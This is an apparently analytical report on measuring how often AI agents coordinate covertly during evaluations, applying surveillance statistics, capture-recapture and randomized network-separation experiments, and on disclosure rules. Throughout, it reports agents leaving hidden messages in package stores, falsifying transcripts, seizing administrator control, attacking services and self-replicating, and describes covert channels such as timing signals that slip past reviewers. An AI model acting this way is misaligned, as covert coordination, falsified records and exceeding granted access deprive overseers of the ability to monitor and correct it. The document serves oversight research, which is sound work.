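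Finding coordination in one run does not show that the true rate is above the chosen threshold. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European report on animal disease, gives the same warning about a single positive result. If researchers with a perfect search found coordination in one run out of 15, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be 0.2% to 32%.

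### How many independent observations are there?

Guan and colleagues' worm reached about 20 hosts per run, or 306 over the 15 runs. Counting replicas instead of runs would give a tighter limit, but only by treating each replica as a separate test. On that assumption, a perfect search that found nothing would rule out hidden coordination in more than about 1% of replicas.

But replicas in the same run share a network, and coordination takes at least two of them. If one replica is exchanging messages, others in its run probably are too. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the standard correction for animals that live in the same herd. It divides the number of observations by the design effect,

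D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of observations in each group and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). In Stevenson's example, an aid project visits 75 households in each village to find out whether people still use a donated stove. Even with ρ at only 0.2, the design effect is 15.8, so each village is worth about as much as five households chosen from all over the province.

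For the worm, b is 20.4. If ρ were 0.5, the 306 replicas would count as about 29 independent ones, and the limit would be about 10%. If ρ were 1, they would count as exactly 15, and the limit would return to 18.1%. Values above 0.4 are uncommon in studies of disease, according to Stevenson, but coordination is a property of a group, so its ρ could easily be higher, which makes counting runs safer.

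Even whole runs may not be independent. Suppose researchers carry out 15 runs in three batches of five, and results within a batch are slightly correlated (ρ = 0.2) because the runs share a pool of processors. The design effect is then 1.8, so the 15 runs give about as much information as eight independent ones, and the limit rises from 18.1% to roughly 30%. With a sensitivity of one half, the limit is about 60%.

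More runs on the same network also can't show what would happen on a different one. A thousand runs in which no hidden coordination was found would be good evidence about that network, but if it has no convenient place to leave a message, they would be poor evidence about a company network that has one.

### Turning a limit into a probability

The 95% limit means that if the rate were any higher than 18.1%, a result with no detected coordination would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 18.1%. To get the probability that the agents coordinate, researchers have to say how likely they thought it was beforehand.

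AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance*, from an animal health consultancy, gives the calculation. If P is the earlier probability that a herd has the disease and S is the chance that the whole round of testing would find it, then after a clean result

probability of freedom = (1 − P) / (1 − P × S)

For simplicity, suppose a model either never coordinates in secret or does so in 20% of runs. If the test detects hidden coordination in half of the runs where it occurs, 15 runs would have a 79% chance of exposing a model that coordinates. If those runs find nothing, someone who initially gave the two possibilities equal odds should lower the chance of hidden coordination to 17%, and someone who was 90% sure that the model coordinates should lower it to 65%.

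The usual objection to this method is that people will disagree about the starting probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for using the available information anyway, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". A deliberately cautious limit can mislead people who use it in later calculations as if it were a best guess.

OpenAI's research model had learned to collaborate, so the same 15 clean runs should leave people more worried about it than about a model without that training.

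### Planting channels to measure sensitivity

All of these calculations need an estimate of the reviewers' sensitivity. To get one, researchers can plant hidden coordination messages in some records, mix those with untouched records, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which are which. The estimate is the share of records with planted messages that the reviewers catch.

The planted messages should stay out of reach of the agents under test. At OpenAI, agents that found other agents' notes began writing their own, so a planted note could start the behaviour researchers are trying to measure. Researchers can instead add the messages to a copy of the records after the run, but this tests only the reviewers and not the recording equipment. To test both, they can have simple scripted programs pass messages on a separate copy of the network, then check whether the messages reach the records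 and whether the reviewers spot them.

A few plants give only a rough estimate of reviewers' sensitivity. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, the estimate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%. If sensitivity is really 27%, 15 clean runs would only limit hidden coordination to about 67% of runs. If reviewers catch 50 out of 100, the low end of the interval is 40% and the limit is about 45%. If they catch all 20 plants, the zero-event formula applies to misses. It gives a miss rate of up to 14%, so sensitivity is at least 86%.

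The measured sensitivity holds only for channels like the planted ones. Suppose researchers plant 50 written notes and 50 signals in the timing of requests, and reviewers catch 45 of the notes and 5 of the timing signals. The overall sensitivity is 50%, but this describes an equal mix of the two. If the agents use only timing, the real sensitivity is 10%, and 15 clean runs set no limit on how often they coordinate. Reporting the two figures separately would be better.

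Tests for animal disease show how much a detector's performance can differ between controlled conditions and real use. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a blood test for a viral disease of cattle that had a sensitivity of 83% under experimental conditions but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia put it at 75–80%, so the gap was probably smaller than it first appeared. Hidden coordination can be harder to detect than a known disease, because agents may invent a channel that nobody thought to plant in a test, or send so little through it that no detector could find it.

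A team that planted only notes in files would have learned little about its chances of finding the messages that agents at OpenAI put in the names of made-up web pages.

### Comparing two searches

Once researchers have found some channels, they can use the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how many they missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It is often named after Carl Petersen, who marked fish in Denmark in the 1890s, and Frederick Lincoln, who estimated North American duck numbers from leg bands in 1930.

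Suppose one search finds 40 channels, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second search found 20 of the 40 channels that the first had found, so its sensitivity seems to be one half. If its 30 channels are half of all the channels there are, the total is 60:

total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the two searches found 50 different channels (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about 10 that neither found. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the total is roughly 50 to 70.

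The method can't be used when both searches find nothing, because there are no findings to compare. It also depends on two assumptions that are doubtful for hidden channels.

One assumption is that each search has some chance of finding every channel. Suppose another 100 channels exist that neither search can detect, perhaps because they use a service that nobody recorded. The searches would still find 40 and 30 channels, with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 160. Researchers could not detect this error from the lists, however many times they repeated the two searches.

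The other assumption is that each search is no more likely to find a channel the other found than one it missed. Suppose there are really 100 channels. Independent searches that find 40 and 30 of them should have about 12 in common, which gives the right total of 100. But if both searches are good at spotting plain English and bad at spotting anything else, they might have 20 in common, and the estimate drops to 60. Together they would have found 50 different channels, so researchers would think they had missed 10 when they had missed 50.

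The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers text and the other covers timing, they might have only six channels in common, and the estimate would be 200. But overly similar searches are the more likely problem, since a team will tend to use the same staff, records and AI model for both.

METR's investigation shows why a second search is useful. METR ran twelve searches over its full set of transcripts, each for a different behaviour. The search for messages outside the main board found several channels but missed one, in which agents wrote in the property fields of stored items. METR found that channel through its search for agents that had deleted or edited messages.

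But all twelve searches used GPT-5.6 Sol. Channels that this model tends to overlook could be missing from every list, so a capture–recapture estimate based on those lists would probably be too low. A better second search would use a different model, or a person for part of the records.

### Checking one set of records against another

How much can be ruled out depends first on how much of the activity the records contain, and then on how well reviewers read them. METR and Redwood Research checked how complete the records were by comparing two separate sources, the messages on the board and the agents' transcripts. They drew a random sample of 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the moment each one was written.

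| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 | 86% to 97% |
| Found at least a likely author | 99 | 95% to 100% |

The intervals use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. METR concludes that its transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, and that the agents in them were responsible for "well over 95%" of it. Both are reasonable best estimates, but the lower end of the second interval is 94.6%, so the sample alone doesn't quite establish "well over 95%".

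Most of the messages without a matching action were unmatched because the transcripts had gaps. Some agents posted after their transcripts had ended, one about three and a half hours later. Two messages came from an agent whose container had reset, wiping the record and the agent's memory. The agent later noticed messages on the board that it didn't remember sending. A separate estimate, based on how long resets lasted, put the loss from resets at 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the sample.

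The audit was most useful when it gave a bad result. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew a sample of 100 messages for these too. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could identify who wrote only three of them. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly for the writers of the same 15 messages and found six.

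With only 15 messages, these results are very imprecise. Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of 4% to 48%, and six out of 15 with 16% to 68%. Still, if the six matches were correct, the first search had found at most half of what was there.

OpenAI also repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It sampled 2,000 messages, found about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to the 285 transcripts. METR puts the share at roughly 30%, allowing for matches the search missed. The share of all messages on the board could be different, since this estimate covers only those about the attack.

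OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This brought the total to about 1,300. METR had been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With the new transcripts, it could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them and piece together the large group projects. It also learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts, and that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in one of the projects, usually referred to the agent that was organising much of the work.

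A team could read every record it had, make few mistakes, and still miss the main organiser if most of the relevant records were elsewhere. METR's second report warned that its transcripts contained a minority of the activity related to the attack. Without the audit, it could not have given a figure.

A team running a cyber range could check how complete its logs are by recording network traffic from outside the virtual machines, picking 100 connections at random, and looking in the agents' logs for the command that made each one. If it found 93 of the commands, its logs would be fairly complete for network activity. If it found only 30, it would need to improve its logging before trying to read the logs more carefully.

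### What the sample left out

METR drew its 100 messages from one part of one package store, so they are good evidence about that part but don't show whether agents used channels elsewhere. If agents had also exchanged a million messages through an outside website, METR would still have got the same figures of 93 and 99.

Vets have the same difficulty when they can't visit every district. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)* reports tests for a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia. The researchers excluded unsampled areas from their calculations and stated that the results were valid only for the areas they sampled.

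METR's sample also left out the files agents posted, anything posted after 13 July, and any message an agent had deleted before OpenAI copied the store. METR looked for successful deletions and found none. But OpenAI reports that agents had administrator control of the store by 19 July, the day before it made the copy, and METR had no transcripts from that period.

The evidence about channels elsewhere is weaker. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the package store. METR's understanding is consistent with this estimate, but METR did not check it carefully. METR's searches of the transcripts suggest that channels outside the store carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

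Those searches covered transcripts that OpenAI had chosen, most because the agents in them had used the main board and the rest because they showed signs of the intrusion. An agent that used only some other channel and took no part in the attack would probably not be among them. The searches could therefore find other channels used by agents on the board, but had little chance of finding a separate group that had never used it.

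The way to look for such a group is to draw transcripts at random from all the agents OpenAI launched. Suppose there were 20,000 agents, of which 1,200 were on the board, and METR read 300 transcripts from the other 18,800. If it found no unauthorised messages and never missed any, it could put an upper limit of about 190 on the number of agents communicating elsewhere. If it caught only half the cases, the limit would be about 370. A group of either size would be large enough to matter, but much smaller than the one on the board.

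Random draws avoid the problem of replicas that resemble each other. The agents on the board were closely connected, but drawing one of them doesn't make the next draw more likely to pick another agent from the board. However, the limit applies only to that set of agents, so a new evaluation needs a new sample.

The same approach could have revealed the board. If 6% of the agents were on it and reviewers recognised half of those agents' transcripts, a random sample of 99 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one they recognised. METR spent about $300 per transcript on computing, so 99 would have cost around $30,000, and probably less, since METR ran many searches on each one. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents instead of 20,000, only 2.4% would have been on the board, and a 95% chance would have required 249 transcripts.

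Researchers can reduce the sample further by looking where coordination is most likely. Meletis and colleagues recommend this for animal disease, where vets can concentrate on the herds at greatest risk. At OpenAI, tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board. If the agents were split in the same proportions, about a quarter of those with unsolved tasks were on the board, and a sample of 23 agents with unsolved tasks would have been enough. But researchers who read only those transcripts could not put an upper limit on how much coordination there was among agents with other tasks.

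## Can an experiment measure the effect of coordination without seeing the channel?

An experiment can do this if researchers release the same agents into two versions of one network. In one version, replicas share services as usual, while in the other, nothing that one replica writes can reach another. If researchers assign runs to the two versions at random and inspect the hosts to count how many the agents spread to, the difference between the average counts estimates how much communication over the removed routes added to the spread. Researchers don't have to find or read any messages, so the estimate includes channels they didn't think of.

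In a third version, researchers can isolate the effect of the hidden coordination by starting from the separated network and adding back only the channels they know about. In the earlier invented example, agents took 20 hosts, of which 6 depended on shared passwords and 4 on hints in file names. Connected runs would average 20 hosts, runs with only the password store 16, and separated runs 10. The 4-host difference between the connected runs and the password-store runs is the effect of the hints. The password store would have to reject anything that isn't a password, or agents could put the hints there instead.

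Random assignment protects the comparison from accidents. In ten of the worm study's 15 runs, a set-up mistake made one host impossible to break into. The worm broke into that host in four of the other five runs. If all ten faulty runs had been in the same group, they would have created a false difference of about half a host between the groups.

### How many runs are needed

The answer depends on how much the number of hosts varies from run to run. Guan and colleagues report an average of 20.4 ± 3.2 hosts but don't say what the 3.2 represents.

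The number after the ± can't be a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. They report the number of hosts under administrator control in the same style, as 23.1 ± 3.9. If 3.9 were a standard error, the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary, would be 3.9 × √15, or about 15 hosts. But the host-by-host results allow a standard deviation of at most about 9 hosts, even if the worm took the harder hosts only in runs where it also took all the easier ones.

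The 3.2 is probably the standard deviation. It could also be half the width of a 95% confidence interval, but the figure for generations, 5.1 ± 1.1, makes this unlikely. Only two runs reached the seventh generation, so for 1.1 to be a half-width, a few runs would have had to stall at the first or second generation while most of the others reached the sixth.

With n runs on each side, the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect is about

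2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

The factor of 2.8 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the calculated size (80% power). With 15 runs on each side, that difference is 3.3 hosts, or 16% of the worm's average. (If 3.2 is a half-width after all, it is about 6 hosts.) The table shows how long the runs would take on Guan and colleagues' equipment, at 15 runs a week.

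| Difference to detect | Runs on each side | Weeks on the same equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 hosts | 15 | 2 |
| 2 hosts | 41 | 6 |
| 1 host | 161 | 22 |

In the worm study, about four of the hosts taken per run depended on a password found elsewhere. Comparing 15 runs with sharing to 15 without would detect the effect 93% of the time if sharing was responsible for all four hosts, but only 40% of the time if it was responsible for two. Even if both groups averaged the same number of hosts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 2.4 hosts fewer to 2.4 more.

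*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used the same kind of comparison in a simulated market. Sellers could message each other in ten trading sessions but not in another ten. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped on both outcomes in the results table, so ten sessions per condition left the size of the effect unclear.

An average can also hide coordination that is rare but powerful. If agents coordinated in one connected run out of 15 and gained ten hosts, the average would rise by only 0.7 hosts. Researchers should also look at unusual runs individually.

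### Making the comparison fair

Both sides of the comparison need many agents, because comparing a connected group with a single agent would mix the effect of communication with the effect of making more attempts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) avoids this by including "independent" agents, which work in parallel and send their results only to a collector, alongside "decentralized" agents, which all message each other.

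The test should also allow for the possibility that communication makes the agents perform worse. *PACE* (2026), a review of experiments with groups of agents, reports that groups beat repeated sampling from a single model in only 24% of 360 comparisons. One of the studies it covers found that using a group improved results on tasks that divide easily into parts and worsened them on tasks whose steps depend on each other. Spreading through a network involves both kinds of task, because agents can divide up the hosts but each break-in is a sequence of dependent steps.

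If all the runs share one pool of processors, as in the worm study, connected runs that spread faster would send more requests and could slow the separated runs. This would exaggerate the difference between them. Reserving an equal share of the pool for each run would prevent this.

Researchers should also decide in advance what to do with runs that break down. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested single agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 on a practice network, eight of ten runs ended early because of dropped connections and similar faults. If coordination itself causes breakdowns, as it did when agents at OpenAI overloaded the package store, discarding the failed runs could remove the ones with the most coordination.

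### Removing the messages but keeping the service

Agents may need a shared service for their own work. Without a package store they can't install software, and without a place to keep notes they may forget what they have tried. If researchers remove the service, the agents could spread less for reasons unrelated to communication.

An experiment can measure the effect of coordination without seeing the channel by comparing agents that share it with agents that each have a private copy. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using a store where agents publish findings and search for those of others. Groups of four agents had either one shared store, a private store each, or no store.

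| Task | Shared store | Private stores | No store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a large set of documents | 55.1% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Writing computer-checked proofs | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixing software faults | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Finding contradictions in documentation | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

On the first task, giving agents somewhere to keep their own notes added 8.8 percentage points, and letting them read other agents' findings added another 8.3. Without the middle column, a reader would attribute the whole 17.1-point difference between the first and last columns to communication.

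The effect also depends on how the service works. Search results in this store favoured findings that other agents had built on. When Qi and colleagues removed that feature, the score of eight agents on the first task fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. An estimate from one kind of store may therefore not apply well to another, such as a package store that agents have turned into a message board.

### Delivering, replacing or blocking one message

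When researchers already suspect a particular message, they can test its effect directly. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Verifiable Latent Alignments for agents that communicate by passing each other lists of numbers from inside the model, which never appear in the written transcript. The system records each private message and the receiver's next public action. It then compares otherwise identical interactions in which the message is delivered, replaced with an ordinary one from the same sender, or blocked.

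The sender keeps its harmful goal when the system blocks the message, so only the delivery changes. If the receiver's harmful behaviour then disappears, the message probably caused it.

The researchers tested this in a simulated auction where some bidders belonged to a cartel that wanted to keep prices low. Besides the three conditions above, they ran auctions with independent bidding, ordinary private messages with no cartel, and a cartel that stated its plans in public text. With three of the four models, secret collusion raised the share of very low bids by 56 to 63 percentage points and cut revenue by 11 to 12 credits. With the fourth, Vicuna-7B, the share rose by 17 points and revenue barely changed.

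But those figures compare the secret cartel with independent bidders, who had no cartel goal, so they combine the effect of the goal with the effect of the message. Comparing delivered with blocked messages would separate the two. Kaur and colleagues use that comparison inside their detector, but they don't report how the share of low bids differed between delivered and blocked messages.

The detector ranked a colluding case above an innocent one 99.3% of the time when the paired agents ran on the same model, and 85.4% of the time when they ran on different models. In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, comparing each case with its matched controls was enough to rank every case correctly. Looking for unusual messages was much less useful, scoring between 50% (chance) and 67%. These larger tests used few cases, at most 12 groups per setting.

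Replacing the cartel's decisions and messages with neutral ones completely restored normal bidding. The researchers point out that this was bound to happen, because the replacements came from the same neutral runs that defined normal bidding.

The test also made coordination easy for the attackers. The researchers designed the secret signal to produce low bids, and they told the receiver to expect a private message and work out its strategic intent. So the experiment shows that the method can measure a known channel's effect, but not how often agents would invent such a channel.

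On a cyber range, researchers could apply the same idea to a suspicious file. They would save the state of the network just before a replica reads the file, then restart from that point many times with the file intact, replaced or deleted. Each restart would need to last only until the replica had finished with its next target, so it would be far shorter than a seven-day run. However, researchers could use this method only after they had found the file.

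### Checking that separate agents are separate

Separation can fail without anyone noticing. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one, mini-SWE-agent, the default settings put containers that were meant to be separate on the same network. The researchers created three random markers in one container and read all of them from another. They could no longer do this after disconnecting the receiving container from the network. In a second set-up, Harbor, each run had its own network, and the same kind of attempt failed.

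Other leaks occurred outside the network. The scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, used the same workspace for repeated attempts at a task, so one attempt could overwrite another's files.

A team running a spread experiment could use markers in the same way before each separated run. A marker that gets through proves a leak, but if a marker fails to get through, the team has ruled out only the route it tried.

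A leak usually makes the estimate too small. If communication lets the agents reach six more hosts and leaks preserve a third of that benefit, the experiment will measure a difference of only four. So when communication helps the agents, the measured difference is a lower bound on its effect in that network, apart from sampling error.

### What separation can't remove

Tacit coordination needs no messages, so it continues in separated runs. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) shows how large it can be. In a small pilot, four agents played a game in which cooperating benefits an agent only if the others cooperate too. Groups of four different models never cooperated without communication, and cooperated 96.7% of the time when each agent could send one word. Groups of two pairs from the same model family cooperated 52.2% of the time without communication and 100% of the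 time with one word.

Comparing connected and separated runs of the paired groups would correctly measure the effect of communication as 48 points, but it would leave out the 52% that the agents managed without communicating. Replicas of a worm normally all run on the same model, so their tacit coordination could be even stronger.

To spread, a replica has to connect to its target and send it a program, and that program can carry a message. In the worm study, messages could also have passed through the briefings parents gave their new replicas, or through the replicas' requests to the language model, which the parents relayed.

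Researchers can block much of this communication by having the range install a standard copy of the agent whenever a replica takes over a host, and by connecting each host directly to the model. This would replace the worm's own installation step, so the experiment would no longer test whether agents can copy themselves. Even then, a replica that attacks a host can see what earlier attackers did to it, such as changing a password or crashing a service.

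### Partial separation, and what it costs

To separate the replicas completely, researchers would give each one its own copy of the network. They would count a host as taken if at least one replica took it in its copy. With 20 replicas and 33 hosts, a single run would need 660 virtual machines, more than the 495 in all 15 of Guan and colleagues' networks combined.

This design also needs a rule for when each replica starts. Agents that share information take hosts sooner, and those hosts then run more agents. If researchers copy the starting times from a connected run, both sides have the same number of agents, so the comparison leaves out this important part of the effect. If a new replica starts only when an existing one takes a host, the comparison includes it.

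A cheaper option is to keep all the replicas on one network but give each its own login, its own password store and a read-only set of software packages. This needs some extra storage but few extra machines. Replicas can still leave files for each other on the hosts they attack, so the difference measures only the effect of the routes that the researchers removed.

Researchers can test two routes in the same experiment by running every combination of their settings. For example, they could make the password store shared or private, and either keep or delete the files that replicas leave on hosts, which gives four combinations. With 30 runs spread evenly over the four, they could still detect an average effect of about 3.3 hosts for each route, because every run contributes to both comparisons.

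It is harder to test whether one route can substitute for the other. Suppose agents can pass passwords equally well through the store or through files. Removing either one changes nothing, but with both removed the agents spread to four fewer hosts. Researchers who removed only one route at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. With 30 runs, the crossed design can detect a substitution effect only if it is about 6.5 hosts or more. Detecting an effect of 3.3 hosts takes four times as many runs, or eight weeks on the same equipment.

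### Effects that need a larger group

A comparison on 33 hosts measures the effect of communication among a few dozen replicas at most, and communication may be more valuable in larger groups. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the share of correct answers that relied on a document found only by another agent rose from 9% with two agents to 24% with eight.

On the task of finding contradictions, sharing added just 3.4 points for four agents. Groups with a shared store kept improving each time the number of agents doubled, from 29.4% with 16 agents to 50.9% with 128. The researchers didn't run 128 agents with private stores, so it isn't clear how much of that improvement came from communication. On the proof-writing task, most of the improvement had occurred by the time groups reached 16 agents.

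Small experiments may also contain no replica that would start a channel. Suppose one replica in 1,000 would think of leaving the first note. The chance that at least one of 20 replicas does so is 2%, rising to 26% over 15 such runs. Among 10,000 replicas it is almost certain. Connected and separated runs on a small range could therefore give the same result, even though replicas in a large outbreak would coordinate.

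Researchers can partly get around this by supplying the first note themselves and measuring how many replicas follow it. Wu and colleagues used a similar approach to study harmful behaviour, and found that four models took forbidden actions in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of tasks where they inherited another model's half-finished harmful work. Researchers would still need a large number of agents to estimate how often a replica would write the first note itself.

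## How should these results be reported to policymakers?

Researchers should report the number of hosts they counted, without raising it to account for what they may have missed, and state separately how well they searched for hidden coordination. An official who hears only that an AI worm spread to 62% of a network can't tell whether to expect more or less spread on a real one. Current disclosure rules for AI developers cover results much better than they cover what the tests could have missed.

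### What developers have to disclose

The rules in California, New York and the EU cover companies that develop the most advanced models. They would apply to OpenAI's tests of its own agents, but not to the University of Toronto's worm study or to Palisade's experiments.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue releases such a model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The risks include a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight and that contributes to more than $1 billion in damage. The developer doesn't have to give sample sizes, margins of error or the chance that a test missed something.

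A company could therefore write that it found no coordination between agents without saying whether it had looked for any. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A court would have to decide whether such a sentence breaks the ban.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act requires the same transparency reports as California, so it has the same gap. But the state office that will enforce the act can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could make developers disclose how well they searched without passing another law.

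Incident reports probably won't fill the gap. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Agents that leave each other readable notes in a package store may not be deceiving anyone, so a developer could conclude that it has nothing to report.

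The EU comes closest to requiring what officials need. Its voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, and according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, regulators presume that companies following it comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign give the EU's AI Office every evaluation result relevant to understanding a model's serious risks and explain how they ran and scored each test. The code suggests that they show a test is sound by, for example, using large enough samples, measuring statistical power, and describing how the test environment differs from the real world. It also lists self-replication and "colluding" with other AI systems as possible sources of risk, but it doesn't specifically require companies to estimate how much collusion a search would have missed.

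Companies also have to supply at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Five is too few to find most hidden coordination. If 6% of agents were using a message board, as may have happened at OpenAI in July, five random transcripts would include one from those agents only 27% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 50 transcripts would include one about 95% of the time.

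Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal questions later that month, including some about independent evaluations. Companies risk a fine if their answers are incomplete or misleading, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An official who knows to ask a company which channels it monitored therefore has a good chance of finding out.

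### What the press kept and what it dropped

Many officials will first learn of these results from the news. Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *A new AI-powered computer worm* that the Toronto worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines. This repeats a mistake in the study, where the average was 70%. Goldman also wrote that the worm could read new security advisories online in real time, but the researchers had supplied the agents with that information.

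The article doesn't mention that the replicas shared passwords. About halfway through, a security specialist points out that the targets were intentionally vulnerable and that real companies have defences. Guan and colleagues make a similar point in the body of their paper, where they write that the results don't measure the worm's ability to find scattered targets on a mostly well-protected network. But the abstract describes "common, real-world corporate network vulnerabilities" and doesn't mention that the team had put a vulnerability on every host.

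Air and colleagues state in the abstract of Palisade's study that the Claude and GPT models were copying Qwen's weights, but the press dropped this limit. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) opens with AI models that copy themselves, then lists Claude and GPT models among those tested. A reader would naturally assume that Claude had copied its own weights.

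| Limit on the result | In the study's abstract? | In the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Every host on the worm's network had a planted weakness | No | Goldman quotes an outside expert on it |
| In the main worm runs, the model ran on a shared pool of processors | No | Goldman leaves it out |
| Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model | Yes | The Decoder explains it, Live Science leaves it out |
| The 81% success rate excludes runs in which the model refused | No | The Decoder and Live Science both leave it out |

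A cautious report can still leave out important limits. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says in its headline that experts think it is too soon to panic, and it explains that the researchers told the models to replicate. But it quotes an expert on the rise from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models without saying that they were installing another developer's model. Readers need that fact to interpret the 81% more than they need advice about whether to panic.

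The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* handled the simulated figure of 13,000 replicas better, calling it an upper limit in the next paragraph. A handful of articles can't establish a rule, but they suggest that researchers should put the most important limitation in the same sentence as the number, because a journalist may not find it in section 3.4.

### Add a safety margin, or report only what was shown?

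Some people would treat every range result as a lower bound and add a safety margin. The best argument for this is that failing to prepare for a real worm could shut down hospitals, which is much worse than wasting money on unneeded preparations. Results also go out of date quickly. In Palisade's tests, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart, so an official reading about the older one would have needed a very large margin.

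But adding a margin helps only if the original figure is too low. Suppose a quarter of a company's hosts are vulnerable and a worm takes over 62% of those, the same share as in the Toronto study. The worm would then control about 15% of the company's network. Someone who treated 62% as a minimum and added 20 percentage points would predict 82%, more than five times the actual share.

Safety margins also compound when nobody labels them. If a researcher, an adviser and a government agency each multiply a 20% estimate by 1.5 to be safe, the minister receives an estimate of 67.5%. The EU code avoids this by having companies report what their evaluations found, then apply a margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must give the AI Office details of that margin, which should allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities and for how accurate similar assessments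 have been in the past.

The opposite policy is to report only what an experiment showed, because people stop listening to warnings that don't come true. Tornado research provides good evidence of this. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. AI researchers who warn of catastrophe every few months might lose people's attention in the same way, though nobody has measured this and, unlike a tornado warning, a warning about AI worms has no date after which everyone can see that it was false.

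The strongest objection to reporting only what was shown is that it can leave out what an official most needs to know. Between 12 and 26 May, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that its staff had observed no coordination between agents, even though the agents were leaving each other notes on its servers. Readers tend to take a report that no coordination was observed to mean that there was none.

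An official may need to act on a small risk. Suppose a precaution costs €1 million and would prevent a worm from doing €100 million of damage. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of that worm is above 1%. A study that found no hidden coordination, but could have missed it in a third of runs, gives the official no reason to put the chance below 1%, though it doesn't show that the chance is above 1% either.

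It is better to start by reporting only what the researchers showed, as long as the report also describes how hard they looked. Officials can then choose a safety margin that fits each decision, so that a hospital and a marketing agency don't have to use the same one.

### Below the detection limit

When a laboratory tests drinking water for lead and detects none, the standard practice is to report a limit, such as "less than 1 microgram per litre", rather than zero. The limit depends on how little lead the method can reliably detect.

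In 1968, Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards, separated two thresholds that other chemists had often confused. One is the reading at which a laboratory decides that the substance is present, which Currie called the critical level. The other is the detection limit, the true amount that would produce such a reading nearly every time. If readings from clean water average zero and vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the laboratory accepts a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, then

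critical level = 1.645 × σ

detection limit = 3.29 × σ

The detection limit is twice the critical level because readings vary in both directions. Water containing exactly 1.645σ of lead would read below the critical level half the time, so a laboratory that quoted 1.645σ as its detection limit would overstate its ability to detect lead.

A team searching for hidden coordination can make the same mistake by reporting only that its detector has a 5% false-alarm rate. That rate doesn't measure how much the detector would miss. Officials need the equivalent of the detection limit. If a search that catches half of all cases finds nothing in 15 runs, this would be "hidden coordination in less than 36% of runs, for channels like those we planted".

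Reporting "less than 36%" instead of zero also lets officials combine studies. Suppose five teams each report 15 clean runs and a sensitivity of one half. If coordination is equally common on all five ranges, the combined 75 runs lower the limit to about 8%. If the teams had each reported only zero, an official could average the results but couldn't tell how uncertain that average was.

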